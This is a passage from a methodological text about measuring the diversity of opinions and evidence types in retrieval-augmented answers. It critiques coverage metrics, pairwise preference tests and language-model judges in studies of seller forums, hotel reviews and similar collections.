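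A researcher can sort the evidence behind each opinion into types and count how many types appear. *Prompt, Condition, and Generate* (Christensen, Yadav and Belongie, 2023), a study of debates on Twitter, calls an opinion without evidence a claim and an opinion with evidence an argument.

### Three lists of evidence types

Rinott, Dankin and colleagues (2015), in *Show Me Your Evidence*, built a program that searches Wikipedia articles for evidence supporting a given claim. They distinguish three types:

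- **Study:** results from a quantitative analysis of data, given as numbers or as conclusions.
- **Expert:** testimony from a person or organisation with known expertise or authority on the topic.
- **Anecdotal:** an episode that centres on individuals or has a clear time or place.

For the claim that performance-enhancing drugs can harm athletes, their examples of evidence are a 2006 study of 320 athletes, a cancer agency's classification of steroids, and an Olympic champion's miscarriages after drug abuse. The number of heroin users in the world is a statistic, but it doesn't count as evidence because it doesn't support the claim. A sentence that merely repeats the claim doesn't count either.

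Rinott and colleagues collected 3,057 pieces of evidence on 39 topics. Annotators labelled 1,896 of them as expert, 1,018 as study and 382 as anecdotal, with some pieces given more than one label. The mix depends heavily on the topic. Expert evidence was found for 95% of the claims about US responsibility for the Mexican drug wars, but only 10% of those about banning gambling. Rinott and colleagues expected anecdotes to be more common in sources less scientific than Wikipedia, which would include most forums.

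In *AQE*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2023) extended the list to five types, labelled about 8,400 sentences from Wikipedia, and trained a small language model to recognise the types. The table gives each type's share of the sentences and the model's F-score.

| Type | What it includes | Share of sentences | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Reasons, consequences or elaboration of the claim | 50.4% | 89.8 |
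| Expert | Opinions of authorities, scholars or official bodies | 18.3% | 70.2 |
| Research | Scientific results, statistical reports, surveys | 15.4% | 77.7 |
| Case | Specific real events and examples | 12.8% | 74.3 |
| Others | Anything else | 3.1% | 27.9 |

Human annotators agreed well on these labels, with a kappa of 0.864. The program did best on explanations, which were the most common, and worst on the rare leftover type. A current model would probably do better, but errors on rare types matter more for coverage than for overall accuracy, because coverage gives every type equal weight. A single false label can also make a missing type count as covered. If a program wrongly labels one document in 20 as research, a set of 20 documents containing no research has a 64% chance of being counted as containing some.

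The seller-forum study used a third list of evidence types. For each topic in a post, the labelling model recorded whether the support was personal (firsthand experience), anecdotal (heard from others) or data (specific statistics). Rinott and colleagues would class a seller's own bad experience as anecdotal, but the seller-forum study classes it as personal and uses "anecdotal" only for second-hand stories. The rest of this section calls second-hand stories hearsay.

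### One passage, three scores

Evidence-type coverage is the share of a fixed list of types that appears at least once:

coverage = types present / types on the list.

This is the same calculation as for coverage of viewpoints, and it also depends on the list. Consider this passage in favour of closing bars at midnight:

> I live above a bar on Mill Street, and I haven't slept through a Saturday night since May. Police recorded 212 noise complaints on the street last year. The head of the local sleep clinic warns that broken sleep raises blood pressure. Many residents start work at six and can't make up the lost sleep.

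Here are the labels that each sentence would probably get under the three lists:

| Sentence about | Study, expert, anecdotal | The five AQE types | Seller-forum types |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer's nights | Anecdotal | Case | Personal |
| Police figures | Study | Research | Data |
| The clinic head's warning | Expert | Expert | No clear match |
| Early shifts | No match | Explanation | No clear match |
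| **Coverage** | **3 of 3 (100%)** | **4 of 5 (80%)** | **2 of 3 (67%)** |

The seller-forum coverage score could easily rise to 100%. A labeller who had to choose a type for the clinic head's warning might pick hearsay, since the writer is passing on what someone else said, and that would complete the seller-forum list. Adding "My neighbour says she can't sleep either" would also complete it, without changing the other two scores.

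The count also depends on the unit that gets the label. In the seller-forum study, the labelling model assigned only one type of evidence to each topic in a post, so if a single seller had posted the whole passage, it would have counted as covering just one of the three types.

Some lists also include a category that nobody would want an answer to fill. *AMELIA* (Savingy and Yun, 2025) merged several earlier schemes into five labels: none, anecdotal, expert, explanation and study. The passage about the bars covers all of them except "none", so to reach 100% it would have to include an opinion with no evidence. A coverage score should leave such a category out.

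### Evidence types in the seller-forum study

Agrawal and colleagues calculated evidence-type coverage for the documents a search returned, both from the raw index of original posts and from the enriched index of split and labelled posts. With 20 documents per question, coverage was 44.3% for the raw index and 46.4% for the enriched one, a relative rise of 4.7% that was not statistically significant. When the search used only similarity of meaning, without keywords, coverage fell from 44.3% to 43.8%, a relative drop of 1.1%.

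If the list has three types, these percentages mean an average of 1.33 types per question for the raw index and 1.39 for the enriched one. The difference adds up to about three types over all 48 questions.

But the percentages don't fit a list of three types. Three types and 48 questions make 144 combinations, and no whole number out of 144 rounds to 44.3% or 46.4%. Four types make 192 combinations, and 85 and 89 out of 192 round to the published figures. The paper's coverage percentages for other search depths also fit 192. The researchers probably counted a fourth category that isn't in their instructions to the labelling model, perhaps for missing labels. In that case, the averages are 1.77 and 1.85 types out of four per question, and the enriched index found four extra types across the 48 questions. The search without keywords found one fewer.

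The result also varied with the labelling model. The 4.7% rise comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels, while Mistral's gave 9.4% and Qwen's 8.9%. Because the starting figure is so low, even a 9% rise adds only about one type of evidence for every six to eight questions, if coverage on the raw index was similar.

Coverage also rises with the number of documents, since another document can add a type but can't remove one. For the raw index, coverage was 38.0% with 10 documents and 50.5% with 60. Two systems' scores are therefore comparable only if the systems return the same number of documents, and preferably the same number of relevant ones.

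### How off-topic documents fill categories

A document can fill a category even if it is irrelevant to the question. Suppose someone asks what sellers think of the forum's moderators, and the search returns a large company's post about parcel fees. If the researcher is counting how many business sizes appear among the authors, that post adds one. Random posts would score very well on this measure. With four equally common business sizes, 20 random posts would cover 99.7% of the sizes on average.

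This problem helps explain why the enriched index covered fewer author groups than the raw index overall, but more among on-topic documents. Its coverage of business sizes, for example, was 13.0% lower than the raw index's overall but 9.6% higher among on-topic documents. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the raw index seemed to represent a wider range of sellers only because it returned so many irrelevant posts. Splitting posts may also have contributed, because several documents in the enriched index can come from the same seller.

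Counting only on-topic documents creates a different problem, because the enriched index returned more of them than the raw index (340 against 238 across all 48 questions). A larger sample usually fills more categories, even if it comes from the same mix of people. With 43% more documents, coverage could rise by up to 43% from sample size alone, so the rises of 9.6% for business sizes and 31.6% for experience levels don't prove that the enriched index found a better mix of sellers. For hotels, on-topic coverage of author groups rose by 12.5 to 29.4 percentage points, but the number of on-topic documents rose too.

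The paper reports the same two coverage figures for evidence types, 44.3% and 46.4%, whether it counts all documents or only on-topic ones. This is probably because the labelling model recorded evidence separately for each topic, so a post that doesn't mention the topic has no evidence type to count. The number of distinct emotions, also recorded for each topic, is identical in both tables too. A copying error is still possible. If only on-topic documents counted, off-topic documents don't affect the evidence figures, but sample size still does. The table gives the average number of on-topic documents per question beside the coverage.

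| Documents returned | Raw: on topic | Raw: coverage | Enriched: on topic | Enriched: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 38.0% | 4.9 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 5.0 | 44.3% | 7.1 | 46.4% |
| 40 | 6.8 | 49.5% | 9.8 | 53.1% |
| 60 | 8.0 | 50.5% | 11.4 | 53.6% |

In each row, the enriched index has slightly higher coverage. But when both indexes returned about the same number of relevant documents, the enriched index found slightly fewer types of evidence. With about five relevant documents, its coverage was 40.1%, compared with 44.3% for the raw index. With about seven, it was 46.4%, compared with 49.5%. These differences are small and could be due to chance, but they suggest that the enriched index's small lead came from returning more relevant documents.

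If a category count includes off-topic documents, methods that select documents for variety could score higher by returning them. Thakur and colleagues found that one such method returned mostly off-topic documents, which could still fill many categories.

### Counting stance and evidence type together

An answer with full coverage can still be lopsided, even if every document is relevant. Suppose two answers about the bars each cite six pieces of evidence for early closing and six against. In each answer, three of the twelve pieces are personal accounts, three are hearsay and six are data.

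| | Personal | Hearsay | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, for early closing | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Answer A, against | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Answer B, for early closing | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Answer B, against | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Both answers cover both stances and all three evidence types. But in answer A, the supporters have all the data and the opponents have only stories, so a reader may conclude that the evidence favors one side. Counting combinations of stance and evidence type shows the difference, because answer A has three of the six combinations and answer B has all six.

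Debates about vaccines sometimes look like answer A. According to *Tailoring interventions to suit self-reported format preference does not decrease vaccine hesitancy*, provaccine campaigns often present risks and benefits as statistics, while antivaccine messages commonly use emotional stories of alleged side effects. *Characteristics of Antivaccine Messages on Social Media*, a systematic review, also found personal stories in antivaccine messages.

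The kind of evidence can affect what readers decide. The paper on vaccine hesitancy describes an experiment in which participants saw the rate of side effects for a fictitious vaccine and then read ten personal stories from an online forum. Participants were less willing to get the vaccine when more of the stories reported side effects, even though the rate was the better guide to the risk.

An empty cell in such a table doesn't always mean that the answer is biased, because the evidence may not exist. If nobody has collected data against early closing, an answer can't fairly include any. A better score would therefore use only the combinations found in the source documents:

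joint coverage = combinations in the answer / combinations in the source documents.

If the sources contain only the three combinations that answer A uses, answer A has 100% joint coverage. The system should still tell the reader that it found no data on the other side. Otherwise, the reader can't tell whether the data don't exist or the system failed to retrieve them.

Counting stance and evidence type together also requires more documents and more accurate labels. The raw index returned about five on-topic documents per question, which can't cover all six combinations if each document has one stance and one evidence type. Replacing the two stances with six viewpoints would raise the number of combinations to 18. If a program labels stance correctly 90% of the time and evidence type 80% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent, both labels are right only 72% of the time.

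### Whether more types are better

Guo and colleagues argue that a claim with several types of evidence is more convincing than a claim with only one. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) gives some support for a similar idea. It sorted replies in online debates by whether they appealed to logic, authority or emotion. Replies that combined all three succeeded most often, persuading people in 57% of cases. But people who put more effort into a reply may also use more kinds of appeal, so the combination may not be what persuaded readers. A persuasive reply can also be wrong. In the same study, language models gave more weight than people did to appeals based on authority or personal expertise, which matters if a model judges how well an answer is supported.

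For some questions, one type of evidence is the most useful. If a traveller asks what guests think of a hotel's beds, the best sources are people who slept in them. Replacing one of two firsthand accounts with a rumour would raise coverage on the seller-forum list from one type to two but make the answer worse. Rinott and colleagues note that different types suit different purposes, and that a study is less likely to support a claim of opinion than a claim of fact. A survey could not establish that doping is in the spirit of sport, for example, but a philosopher could argue that it is.

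Fields also rank evidence differently. In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a tool for analysing arguments and showed it to four professionals in hour-long sessions. A lawyer said that a Supreme Court ruling outweighs rulings from lower courts. An immunologist did not treat papers that had not yet been peer reviewed as established evidence. A consultant cared about dates because a text from 2026 might appear beside a diagram from 2019. Four people can't represent their professions, but their comments illustrate differences that a label for the type of evidence leaves out. A reviewed trial and an unreviewed one would both be labelled as studies, and a recent court ruling would get the same label as one that a higher court has overturned.

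Data can also be poor evidence. *Repertoires of Vaccine Refusal in Romania* describes antivaccine websites from 2018 that were full of statistics about supposed harms. Those sites would get the same credit for "data" as a health agency's report. Vink and colleagues suggest that language models collect details such as a source's date and authority, and that experts decide how much weight to give them. A coverage score could help in the same limited way, by showing when an answer relies entirely on hearsay, but it can't determine whether the evidence is good enough.

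### Evidence in essays written with language models

Even if a search finds firsthand accounts, a language model may replace them with other kinds of support when it writes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a language model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, as much as they liked. About half of those 55 used it little or not at all.

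GPT-4o classified the arguments in the essays by type. People who had the model write much of their essay used statistics and expert opinion significantly more often than people who wrote alone, who relied more on personal experience. The heavy users chose to rely on the model, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. Participants weren't allowed to consult other sources while writing, so many of the statistics presumably came from the model. The classification didn't cover whether the statistics were correct.

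The same study included a test without this self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three language models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and asked them to revise the essays using an expert's feedback. The models often removed anecdotes and personal examples. When asked for minimal edits, they also cut pronoun use by 31–56%, while students who revised their own essays changed their pronoun use very little. The drop in pronouns is consistent with the shift towards impersonal writing, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the revised essays contained less personal evidence.

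A RAG system also rewrites other people's texts, so it could lose personal evidence in a similar way. It might turn "I waited 17 days for a reply" into "Response times are slow", which no longer shows that the evidence is one person's experience. This doesn't always happen, since both sample answers published in the seller-forum study mention a seller who waited 17 days without a response. But Agrawal and colleagues counted evidence types only in the retrieved documents. Labelling the answers with the same list would show how often such details are lost.

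## What a pairwise preference test can show

Readers see a model's answer but not the documents behind it, so a wider spread of sentiment in those documents helps them only if it noticeably changes the answer. Agrawal and colleagues checked this with a pairwise preference test, in which a judge sees two answers to one question and picks one. Five colleagues compared 48 pairs of answers, one pair for each question about the seller forums. In each pair, a model had written one answer from the raw index and the other from the enriched index. The answers appeared in random positions without labels, and the judges had to choose the one that "better reflects a diverse and holistic range of opinions".

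The enriched answer won on 38 of the 48 questions, or 79.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 65.0% to 89.5%. In *Beyond Factual Grounding*, an earlier version of the paper, the researchers concluded that this result validated their automatic metrics. In the current version, they acknowledge that the study didn't measure what readers infer from an answer.

### From 38 wins to a valid metric

The result supports the spread of sentiment as a measure of diversity only if all of these claims are true:

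- The enriched answers would also win on other topics.
- The judges chose answers for their range of opinions, not for their length or style.
- The judges could tell which answer better reflected what sellers think.
- The enriched answers won because the posts behind them had a wider spread of sentiment, and not because of something else that the enriched index changed.
- Spread also predicts which answer people prefer in other comparisons.

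### Forty-eight questions about four topics

The published interval is the one the standard exact formula gives for 38 successes in 48 independent trials. The paper attributes it to a bootstrap, a method that resamples the data many times. But resampling 48 pairs would normally give limits that are multiples of 1/48, such as 64.6% or 66.7%, and the published lower limit is 65.0%.

The questions aren't independent, though, because there are twelve on each of only four topics. "What do sellers think about the moderators?" and "How do sellers feel about the moderators?" probably retrieve many of the same posts, so an index that wins on one is likely to win on the other.

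Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of questions per topic and ρ is the correlation between the results of two questions on the same topic. Dividing 48 by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent questions. The true correlation is unknown, so the table shows what happens under several assumed values.

| Assumed correlation within topics | Equivalent independent questions | 95% interval |
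|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 66% to 88% |
| 0.1 | 22.9 | 59% to 91% |
| 0.2 | 15 | 54% to 92% |
| 0.3 | 11.2 | 50% to 94% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 43% to 95% |

(These intervals use Wilson's formula, which works with fractional numbers of questions. At zero correlation it gives a slightly narrower interval than the published one.)

With a correlation of 0.3 or more, the interval includes 50%, so the test can't rule out that judges had no preference. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the method works poorly with so few topics. The 38 wins could be split 10, 10, 9 and 9 across the four topics, which would be a steady advantage, or 12, 12, 12 and 2, which would mean the enriched index lost badly on one topic. If each topic counted as a single trial, even four wins out of four would happen by chance one time in 16.

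Thakur and colleagues dealt with the same problem when they measured retrieval distances for *WARP*. They resampled whole topics instead of single questions. Their greedy method's average improvement was 5.3 points on four forum topics (interval 0.7 to 10.4) and 10.9 points on ten hotel topics (interval 8.3 to 13.4).

### How five votes became one

Five judges voting on 48 pairs could cast up to 240 votes, but the published result counts only 48 outcomes. The paper doesn't explain how the votes led to those outcomes. Perhaps every judge voted on every pair and the majority decided, or perhaps the judges divided the pairs among themselves.

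The difference matters because a majority vote exaggerates a mild preference. Suppose each judge independently chooses the enriched answer with probability p, the same for every pair. The chance that at least three of five choose it is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵,

which equals 0.792 when p is about 0.668. So if the majority decided, a single reader may have preferred the enriched answer only about two times in three. That would be the more useful figure, since most people read an answer alone.

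The 79.2% may understate how well the enriched answer did. *Beyond Factual Grounding* says that judges could call a tie, so some of the ten pairs that the enriched answer didn't win may have been ties, but the percentage counts all ten the same as losses.

### What else differed between the answers

The enriched index changed other things besides the spread of sentiment. It returned more posts about the topic, and an answer based on more of these posts can include more opinions even if the spread of sentiment stays the same. Its documents also contained labels for sentiment and kind of seller, which the model could read while writing.

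In the published sample answers about forum moderators, the answer from the raw index opens by saying that there are several perspectives, while the enriched answer opens by calling opinions "mixed but generally positive". Agrawal and colleagues consider the second opening better because it directly addresses what sellers think. But the model could have taken that summary from the labels, without seeing a more varied set of posts.

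The same 38 wins would equally support any other metric that rose. The enriched index increased the spread of sentiment, the share of on-topic posts, and the number of distinct emotions (by 23.6%). It also reduced the variety of business sizes among the authors, so by the same reasoning the test would count against variety of authors as a measure of diversity. One comparison between two indexes can't establish which of these changes the judges responded to.

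The study's data would allow a better test, because they include both the change in spread and the judges' preference for each of the 48 questions. If spread affects preference, the enriched answer should win most often on the questions where spread rose most. Spread rose most for questions about effects on sellers' businesses and least for questions about their experiences. A similar win rate for both types would suggest that the judges were responding to something else.

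### What a judge can't see

A judge can't notice a view that is missing from both answers. Suppose sellers hold ten distinct views of the moderators, and one answer includes three while the other includes four. A judge who picks the fuller answer is right, but both answers omit at least six views. The judge would make the same choice if the answers included eight and nine views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues object to pairwise tests of pluralism in general because they compare two answers with each other, but not with the full range of reasonable views. A judge who doesn't see the source posts may also give an answer credit for a view the model made up.

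A judge also cannot tell whether the proportions are right without knowing the true ones. For the hotel where 40% of guests complain of noise, a summary that reports an even split may sound more balanced than an accurate one. The question in the seller-forum test was about a range of opinions, so a judge could reasonably have preferred an answer that exaggerated the disagreement.

### A panel of five language models

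Five language models judged *WARP*'s answers: Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3, Amazon Nova Pro and DeepSeek v3.2. Their verdicts are evidence of what these models prefer, and people might choose differently.

On each of the 156 questions, five judges compared an answer based on an ordinary search with one based on another method's selection. Each judge saw the pair twice, once in each order. If its choice changed with the order, its vote counted as a tie. A method won a comparison only if at least three judges chose its answer.

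The table shows the results for answers written from five documents. The last column uses sets of 20 documents and gives the Wasserstein-1 distance between the selected documents' sentiment and the population's, averaged over all questions. For an ordinary search, the distance was 12.7.

| How the method chose documents | Won | Lost | Tied | Share of decided pairs won | Share of all pairs won | Distance |
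|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in proportion | 66 | 28 | 62 | 70% | 42% | 3.8 |
| Matching blended with relevance | 44 | 10 | 102 | 81% | 28% | 4.2 |
| Greedy matching | 51 | 8 | 97 | 86% | 33% | 4.7 |
| Varied sentiment | 54 | 7 | 95 | 89% | 35% | 7.7 |
| Varied meaning | 39 | 8 | 109 | 83% | 25% | 9.4 |
| Varied sentiment blended with relevance | 50 | 11 | 95 | 82% | 32% | 9.6 |
| Random choice | 16 | 36 | 104 | 31% | 10% | |

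The paper's abstract states that the panel preferred *WARP*'s answers in up to 86% of decided comparisons. That figure comes from the greedy method, which won 51 of its 59 decided comparisons. It tied another 97, so it won only 33% of all its comparisons.

A judge may produce a tie because it finds two answers equally good or because it favours whichever answer comes first. Nova Pro tied in 79% of its comparisons and Claude in 46%. Thakur and colleagues attribute the higher rates to stronger position bias. They also report that when two judges both made a choice, the judges agreed 85 to 100% of the time. Some agreement is to be expected in those comparisons, because both judges had a clear preference.

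In a separate test with Claude as the only judge, the greedy method won 78 comparisons, lost 21 and tied 57. It won 79% of decided pairs, which is lower than with the full panel, and 50% of all pairs, which is higher. Claude also judged a version of the greedy method that minimises Jensen-Shannon divergence instead of Wasserstein-1 distance. That version won 72% of its decided pairs. The seven-point difference is about one standard error, so this test doesn't show that the choice of distance affects the finished answer.

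### The panel's ranking and the distance ranking

The test does not show whether methods with a smaller distance give better answers. Leaving out random choice, the method with the smallest distance wins the lowest share of decided pairs, and the rank correlation between closeness to the population and win rate is −0.49. If win rate is instead the share of all pairs, the correlation is +0.49, because the method with the smallest distance also had the fewest ties. With only six methods, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

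Part of the mismatch may arise because the distances are for 20 documents, while the answers are based on five. The panel also judged answers based on 20 documents, and the rankings agree better for those, with a correlation of 0.77 when methods are ranked by the share of decided pairs they won. The two methods with the largest distances won 12 of their 38 decided comparisons, while the other four won 98 of 111. However, each method tied in at least 77% of its comparisons.

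Even with 20 documents, the panel's verdicts don't show that matching the population works better than seeking variety. The method that selects for varied sentiment had a much larger distance than the three methods that match shares, but it won 25 of its 28 decided comparisons, while the greedy method won 27 of 32.

### Why "97% decided" doesn't mean 3% ties

In their discussion of limitations, Thakur and colleagues describe the hotel results as "97% decided", the car results as 94% and the forum results as 54%. An appendix shows that the greedy method had 28 wins and one loss for hotels, and 16 wins and one loss for cars. The percentages are therefore the shares of decided comparisons that the method won, not the shares of all comparisons that were decided.

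A discrepancy remains. The appendix says that these counts come from answers based on ten documents, but the greedy method won only 32 comparisons in that test, and 28 plus 16 is already 44. The counts fit the five-document test exactly if the method won seven comparisons and lost six on the forums, which is 54%. The appendix probably gives the wrong number of documents. On that assumption, the results for the greedy method were:

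| Collection | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 28 | 1 | 31 |
| Cars | 16 | 1 | 43 |
| Seller forums | 7 | 6 | 23 |
| All | 51 | 8 | 97 |

Even for hotels, more than half the comparisons were ties. On the seller forums, the panel had no clear preference for the greedy method's answers.

### When fairness means proportion or coverage

The panel usually judged which answer "more proportionally" represented the full range of opinions, "including minority views", an instruction that combined two aims. To separate these aims, Thakur and colleagues had the panel judge the same answers twice more, once by how well they matched the population's shares, which the judges saw, and once by how many distinct viewpoints they contained. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won with five documents.

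| How the method chose documents | Proportion | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling in the population's proportions | 35% | |
| Greedy matching | 34% | 38% |
| Varied sentiment | 26% | 35% |
| Matching blended with relevance | 23% | 36% |
| Varied sentiment blended with relevance | 21% | 30% |
| Varied meaning | 13% | 26% |
| Random choice | 16% | 13% |

Selecting for varied meaning did slightly worse than random choice when judges were asked to look for proportion, but twice as well when they were asked to look for coverage. A researcher could therefore report that this method helps or that it doesn't, depending on one paragraph of the judges' instructions.

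Giving judges the true shares solves a problem with the seller-forum test. But the shares came from the same sentiment labels that the greedy method uses to select documents. If the labels are wrong, the same errors affect both the method's selections and the judges' preferences.

The judges also chose the more informative and the better grounded answer in each pair. The instructions for these two choices were identical both times, so the results should have stayed the same. But the greedy method's win rate fell from 44% to 40% for informativeness and from 28% to 24% for groundedness, and random choice's win rate for groundedness fell from 15% to 8%. Differences of a few points can therefore arise even when the instructions don't change. The greedy method's lead over varied sentiment is larger than most of these shifts on proportion (eight points) but not on coverage (three points).

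As judges, Llama and Mistral agreed more about coverage (kappa = 0.62) than about proportion (kappa = 0.39), even though they had the correct proportions.

### Broad answers can seem biased

A preference test could even penalise broad coverage, depending on its wording. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with Model Slant, a 2025 dataset in which people compared pairs of answers to political questions and judged their slant. Across the seven models and 15 questions that appear in both datasets, the correlation between a model's coverage and its perceived neutrality was −0.41, so models that represented more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted.

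Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a model can appear neutral by giving one generic, centrist answer that leaves out minority views. A model that presents several views may seem biased by comparison, perhaps because readers notice the views they dislike.

But seven models are too few to establish that this happens. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.89 to +0.50, and with seven models a correlation would have to be stronger than 0.75 in either direction to be statistically significant. Another measure, Kendall's tau, was −0.24, which means that the model with higher coverage seemed less neutral in 13 of the 21 possible pairs and more neutral in 8. The result is a good reason not to use perceived neutrality as a substitute for coverage, but it's weak evidence that the two conflict.

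### Ratings that change from one day to the next

A preference test also assumes that judges have preferences to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this assumption for the human ratings that developers use to train models. One person in their data rated the same exchange, a greeting followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When the same person rated two requests that differed only in wording, the scores were more than 15 points apart in 29% of cases.

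One example from Ghafouri and colleagues is especially relevant to answers that present several views. The same person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers point out that such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive, and the rating may depend on which the reader has in mind at the time.

These are ratings of single items, and choosing between two answers is often easier. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Random instability can't explain the seller-forum result, because it pulls the win rate towards 50%. If a fifth of the outcomes had been coin tosses, the enriched answer would have needed to win about 86% of the rest to reach 79.2% overall.

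Judges may also interpret the question differently, which is a more serious problem. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Similarly, one judge may take "a diverse and holistic range of opinions" to mean many separate viewpoints, while another looks for a mix of praise and complaints. Both may answer consistently, so asking them again wouldn't reveal the difference.

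### Length and formatting

Judges often prefer longer answers. Unlike random instability, this preference can make one kind of answer appear better when it isn't. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four language models compared summaries of 200 articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. If the enriched answers in the seller-forum test were usually longer, a preference of this size could produce a result not far from 79.2%.

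The judges in the seller-forum test were people, who also seem to prefer longer answers, though less strongly than language models do. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of models that hold spoken conversations, measured a length bias of 12.9% in people and 17.3% in language models. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human preferences between long answers, GPT-4o disagreed with people on 419 answers in a test sample. It chose the longer answer in 248 of those cases (59%).

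*PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tests judge models in several languages, found that when a model picked a winner between two answers that people considered equally good, it chose the longer one 68.7% of the time. But two small models in the test favoured longer answers slightly less than people did.

A researcher can try to correct for length statistically. *Skewed Score* (2025) describes a model that estimates the preference between two systems and each judge's sensitivity to length at the same time. In simplified form,

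log-odds that answer A wins = preference for system A + length bias × (length of A − length of B).

Setting the length difference to zero in the formula gives an estimate of how often A would win if both answers were equally long. When measuring diversity, this correction can remove a real advantage, because an answer with six viewpoints usually needs more words than one with three. Some of the preference for length may therefore be a preference for coverage. Giving both answers the same word limit would be a better solution, because an answer could then cover more views only by using fewer words for each.

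Formatting can also matter, because a bulleted list may seem to contain more separate views than the same text in a paragraph. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared formatted and plain versions of answers and found that four of five language models favoured formatting more than people did. On the same 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time. The paper acknowledges that two people are a small sample.

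### Judges who agree on the facts and pick different winners

Judges who notice the same qualities in two answers may still choose different winners. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate qualities such as clarity and detail. Excluding two models with severe position bias, models that chose different winners still agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality. Seven people showed the same pattern on 21 selected cases, agreeing 57.6% of the time on the winner and 92.8% of the time on the separate qualities.

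Cao and colleagues explain the difference by the weight that each judge gives to each quality. Their formula for the probability that a judge prefers answer A is

P(A) = σ(b + Σ wᵢdᵢ), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here dᵢ describes which answer has more of quality i, wᵢ is the judge's weight for that quality, and b is a constant. Suppose b is 0 and two judges agree that A contains more viewpoints (d = 1) and that B is clearer (d = −1). A judge with a weight of 2 for viewpoints and 1 for clarity has a 73% probability of preferring A, while a judge with the opposite weights has a 27% probability.

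This suggests testing diversity by asking which answer contains more distinct viewpoints, rather than which is better overall. But agreement on separate qualities isn't always high. When models disagreed on the winner, their agreement on which answer was more factually accurate was only 64.2%.

Judges can also favour one side of a dispute. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on questions that divide people, such as moral dilemmas and political controversies. The models often called the questions debatable when answering them, but declared ties much less often when judging pairs of short texts that argued for opposite sides, even though the instructions allowed ties.

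A model may choose one text over another because it is better argued, so the choice doesn't prove that the model holds an opinion. Radharapu and colleagues found that the quality of the reasoning and its presentation influenced the judges' choices. But in a related test with debates, the rate of ties depended mainly on which model was judging and hardly on which models were debating. A judge's leanings are unlikely to matter much for reviews of a hotel pool, but on political questions a judge might rate an answer as more representative because it gives more space to the side the judge favors. The models in this study are from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

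### What preference tests are good for

Despite these problems, preference tests have practical advantages. They require little work, since 240 votes at two minutes each would take eight hours, whereas OvertonBench collected ratings from 1,208 people. They can also be blind, which prevents judges from deliberately favouring the new system, although colleagues of the researchers might recognise its style. And judges don't automatically prefer every change; *WARP*'s panel preferred ordinary answers to those from randomly chosen documents by 36 to 16.

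Above all, a preference test can show that readers don't notice an improvement in a metric. On the seller forums, *WARP*'s blended method came much closer to the population's opinions, but the panel hardly preferred its answers to ordinary ones. In the life-story answers, the distance between answers had usually increased, but Yao's judges saw no broader range of viewpoints.

A negative result like this is easier to interpret than a positive one if the test is large enough. If readers can't tell two answers apart, the gain in the documents hasn't changed the answers in a way they notice. If they prefer one answer, the reason could be its range of opinions, but also its relevance, length or style.

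A researcher can narrow down the reason for a preference by choosing which answers to compare. In the seller-forum study, for example, the index that split posts without labelling them had a wider spread of sentiment than the enriched index when Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the posts. If judges compared answers from these two indexes, with the same word limit for both, and preferred those from the enriched index, a wider spread of sentiment couldn't be the reason.

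## Testing a diversity metric without asking for a preference

A reader can prefer an answer that gives them a false idea of what people think. Researchers can check for this by testing what readers learned. They can also test a metric without readers by editing a text in a way that should change its score by a known amount, then checking whether it does.

### Asking readers how common each view is

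In a reader-estimate test, each participant reads one answer and then estimates what share of people hold each view. The researcher compares the estimates with the true shares.

Suppose two summaries cover reviews of the hotel where 60% of guests are satisfied and 40% complain of noise. Summary A has two bulleted lists of equal length, one of praise and one of complaints. Summary B is a plain paragraph that says four guests in ten complained. The table gives invented results for 100 judges who compare the summaries, and for three other groups of 100 people who estimate the share of complaints.

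| | Judges who prefer it | Average estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 70% | 50% | 10 points |
| Summary B | 30% | 41% | 1 point |
| No summary | | 35% | 5 points |

Summary A wins the preference test easily, but its readers' answers are less accurate than those of people who guessed without reading anything. Detecting this requires a comparison group that sees no summary.

An average can also hide large errors. If half the readers guess 10% and the other half guess 70%, the average is exactly right, although every reader is wrong by 30 points. It's safer to calculate each reader's error first and then take the average:

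error = (1/n) Σ |eᵣ − p|,

where eᵣ is the estimate of reader r, p is the true share and n is the number of readers.

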